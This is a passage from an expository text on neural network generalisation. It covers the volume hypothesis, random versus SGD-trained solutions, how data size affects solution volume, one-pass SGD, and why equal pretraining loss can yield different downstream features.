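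The accepted networks had about the same test accuracy as networks trained with SGD, even though LeNet can also fit such a training set and get 10,000 test images wrong. But Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights to a standard size. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most randomly drawn networks have a higher loss.

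Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with starting SGD from weights between −1 and 1. These weights are large for this network, so its outputs are also large. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradient are tiny, and SGD practically stops. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With these starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for random draws. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Random draws did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its predicted classes.

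Peleg and Hein also started SGD from randomly drawn networks that already classified the training images correctly, and SGD improved almost all of them. So with very little data, SGD has a clear advantage over drawing such networks at random.

### How the advantage changes with more data

Pakman and colleagues sampled binary-weight networks with up to 600 images and all ten classes. The table shows results for their basic architecture. The random column gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data. Almost any network drawn at random from that group would have a test accuracy close to this value.

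| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, the advantage of gradient descent fell from about 30 percentage points to 14 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. The ratio of errors is less favourable to the volume hypothesis. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. More data therefore makes random networks much better, but on MNIST their errors fell by a smaller proportion than those of trained networks.

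Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random solutions can generalise. They consider ReLU networks of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, and assume that a smaller network of width w and depth d computes the correct function almost exactly. The argument compares two probabilities:

- A network that is wrong on a share Δ of new examples fits n training examples by luck with probability (1 − Δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−Δn).
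- A random draw contains the small network with some probability V. The other units can do almost anything, as long as their connections into the small network's units are close to zero. This fixes only about wWD weights, each to within a narrow range.

Bad networks are rare among the exact fits once e^(−Δn) is well below V. The error of a random exact fit is therefore at most about ln(1/V)/n, or wWD/n times a factor that depends on how precisely each weight must be set and can grow with d. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, reproducing the small network constrains about 100,000 of roughly ten million weights.

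The result depends on the data because no small network computes random labels. Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, but the bound then becomes roughly the width W times the share of wrong labels, up to logarithmic factors. At a width of 1,000, the bound is useless even if only 0.1% of the labels are wrong.

Results differ on which architectures make random solutions generalise well. Peleg and Hein found that random solutions got worse with depth and stayed about the same with width. Alexander and colleagues, by contrast, proved that depth helps in matrix factorisation. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also found that random solutions improved with depth, using a small network on points arranged in spirals. The networks and the amounts of data differ, so none of these trends is a general rule.

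### Why small datasets lead to worse solutions

Fan and colleagues asked why training on 60 MNIST images never finds the solutions found with 60,000, although those solutions also fit the 60 images. They measured the volume around each kind of solution, using the training loss on the 60 images. The solutions found with 60 images had far larger volumes than those found with 60,000, which generalise better. If training tends to end in large regions, it will miss the better solutions. Here the larger, flatter regions generalise worse, contrary to the idea that flat minima generalise better.

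Adding training data almost always shrank the volume of the low-loss region around a solution. Solutions that did not fit the new images disappeared, and smaller regions with better solutions became the largest ones left. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the farthest one could move from a solution before the loss passed a threshold fell by about a third for every tenfold increase in data. Adding mislabelled images led to solutions with much smaller volumes, even when the wrong labels made up only about 3% of the data. Their small volume may explain why ordinary training doesn't find them.

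The pattern failed on a spiral classification task and on modular arithmetic, where training sometimes ended in a smaller region than those around solutions from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together take up more space than a few large ones. Their method measures one region at a time, so it cannot measure this total, and without a way to do so the volume hypothesis is hard to refute.

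In their modular arithmetic experiments on grokking, the volume shrank steadily during training while test accuracy rose, whereas Han and colleagues found that relative flatness improved when test accuracy began to rise. The networks and the measures differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion.

### One pass over fresh data

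These explanations assume a fixed training set that the network fits exactly. A single pass over the data, as is usual for language models, changes the question. If training has not yet used an example z, the current weights w do not depend on z, so the expected gradient on z is the gradient of the population loss:

E[∇L(w; z)] = ∇F(w)

Each step is therefore a noisy gradient step on F itself. The loss on a new batch, measured before the update, is also an unbiased estimate of F. Neither holds on a second pass, because the weights already depend on z.

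Suppose every step in the two-weight example uses a new random input. The second input now varies, so errors in w₂ affect the loss, and training can find the good solution without relying on implicit bias. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at (0, 10), the distance to the correct weights typically falls from 10 to about 0.002 in 100 steps.

The remaining problem is lowering F, which can be hard. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, study a student network of squaring units that learns from a teacher network of the same kind. Early in training, the student gets stuck on a plateau where its weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to the teacher's. The plateau is a saddle with at least one direction of negative curvature. The student's overlap with the teacher grows exponentially, but slowly.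 Their equations imply that leaving the plateau takes roughly ten million examples with six student units, three teacher units, 10,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01. Adding student units speeds this up by only a modest factor.

After the plateau, the student reaches one of infinitely many solutions with zero population loss, all of which are rotations of one another. Bocchi and colleagues show that, for small learning rates, training ends at the solution closest to its starting point. This is again an implicit bias, but it does not affect test error because all these solutions give the same outputs.

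The choice can still matter if someone reuses the hidden units for another task. Suppose the correct output is x₁² + x₂². One network has hidden units that compute x₁² and x₂². A rotated version computes ½(x₁ + x₂)² and ½(x₁ − x₂)², which have the same sum. If the new task is to predict x₁² from a weighted sum of the hidden units, the first network can do it perfectly, but for standard normal inputs the second leaves at least half of the variation in x₁² unexplained.

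### Equal pretraining loss, different results on other tasks

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues found such differences in language models. They trained models to fill in masked words in artificial text generated by random grammars and other known sources. Because they knew the sources, they could compute the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for the grammar data. They could also generate unlimited text, so overfitting was not a concern.

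They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to identify hidden grammatical symbols. The table compares a transformer trained normally with one trained with an extra objective designed to spoil its features. The third row uses the true probabilities of the masked words as features.

| Features from | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
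| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The true probabilities have the lowest possible loss but give the worst results, so predicting the masked words well does not by itself produce useful features. The spoiling objective shows only that features can differ at almost equal loss, but ordinary training also produced differences. Larger models had better features than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points across the three kinds of text. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the pretraining loss had levelled off.

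Liu and colleagues explain this with a form of label noise already in the data. Several words can fit the same gap, so even a perfect model has a positive loss, and its gradient on a single example is usually not zero. They prove that the covariance of these gradients equals the Hessian at such a minimum. In the limit of small learning rates, SGD therefore drifts along the set of minima in the direction that lowers the Hessian trace. In another task on the grammar data, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

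The theory is for SGD, while the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The differences were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching this point on real large-scale text currently takes too much compute. Before that point, a lower pretraining loss generally goes with better results on other tasks.

Flatness cannot explain every difference of this kind. The two networks that compute x₁² + x₂² are rotations of each other, so their Hessians have the same eigenvalues, but only one has the features needed for the new task.
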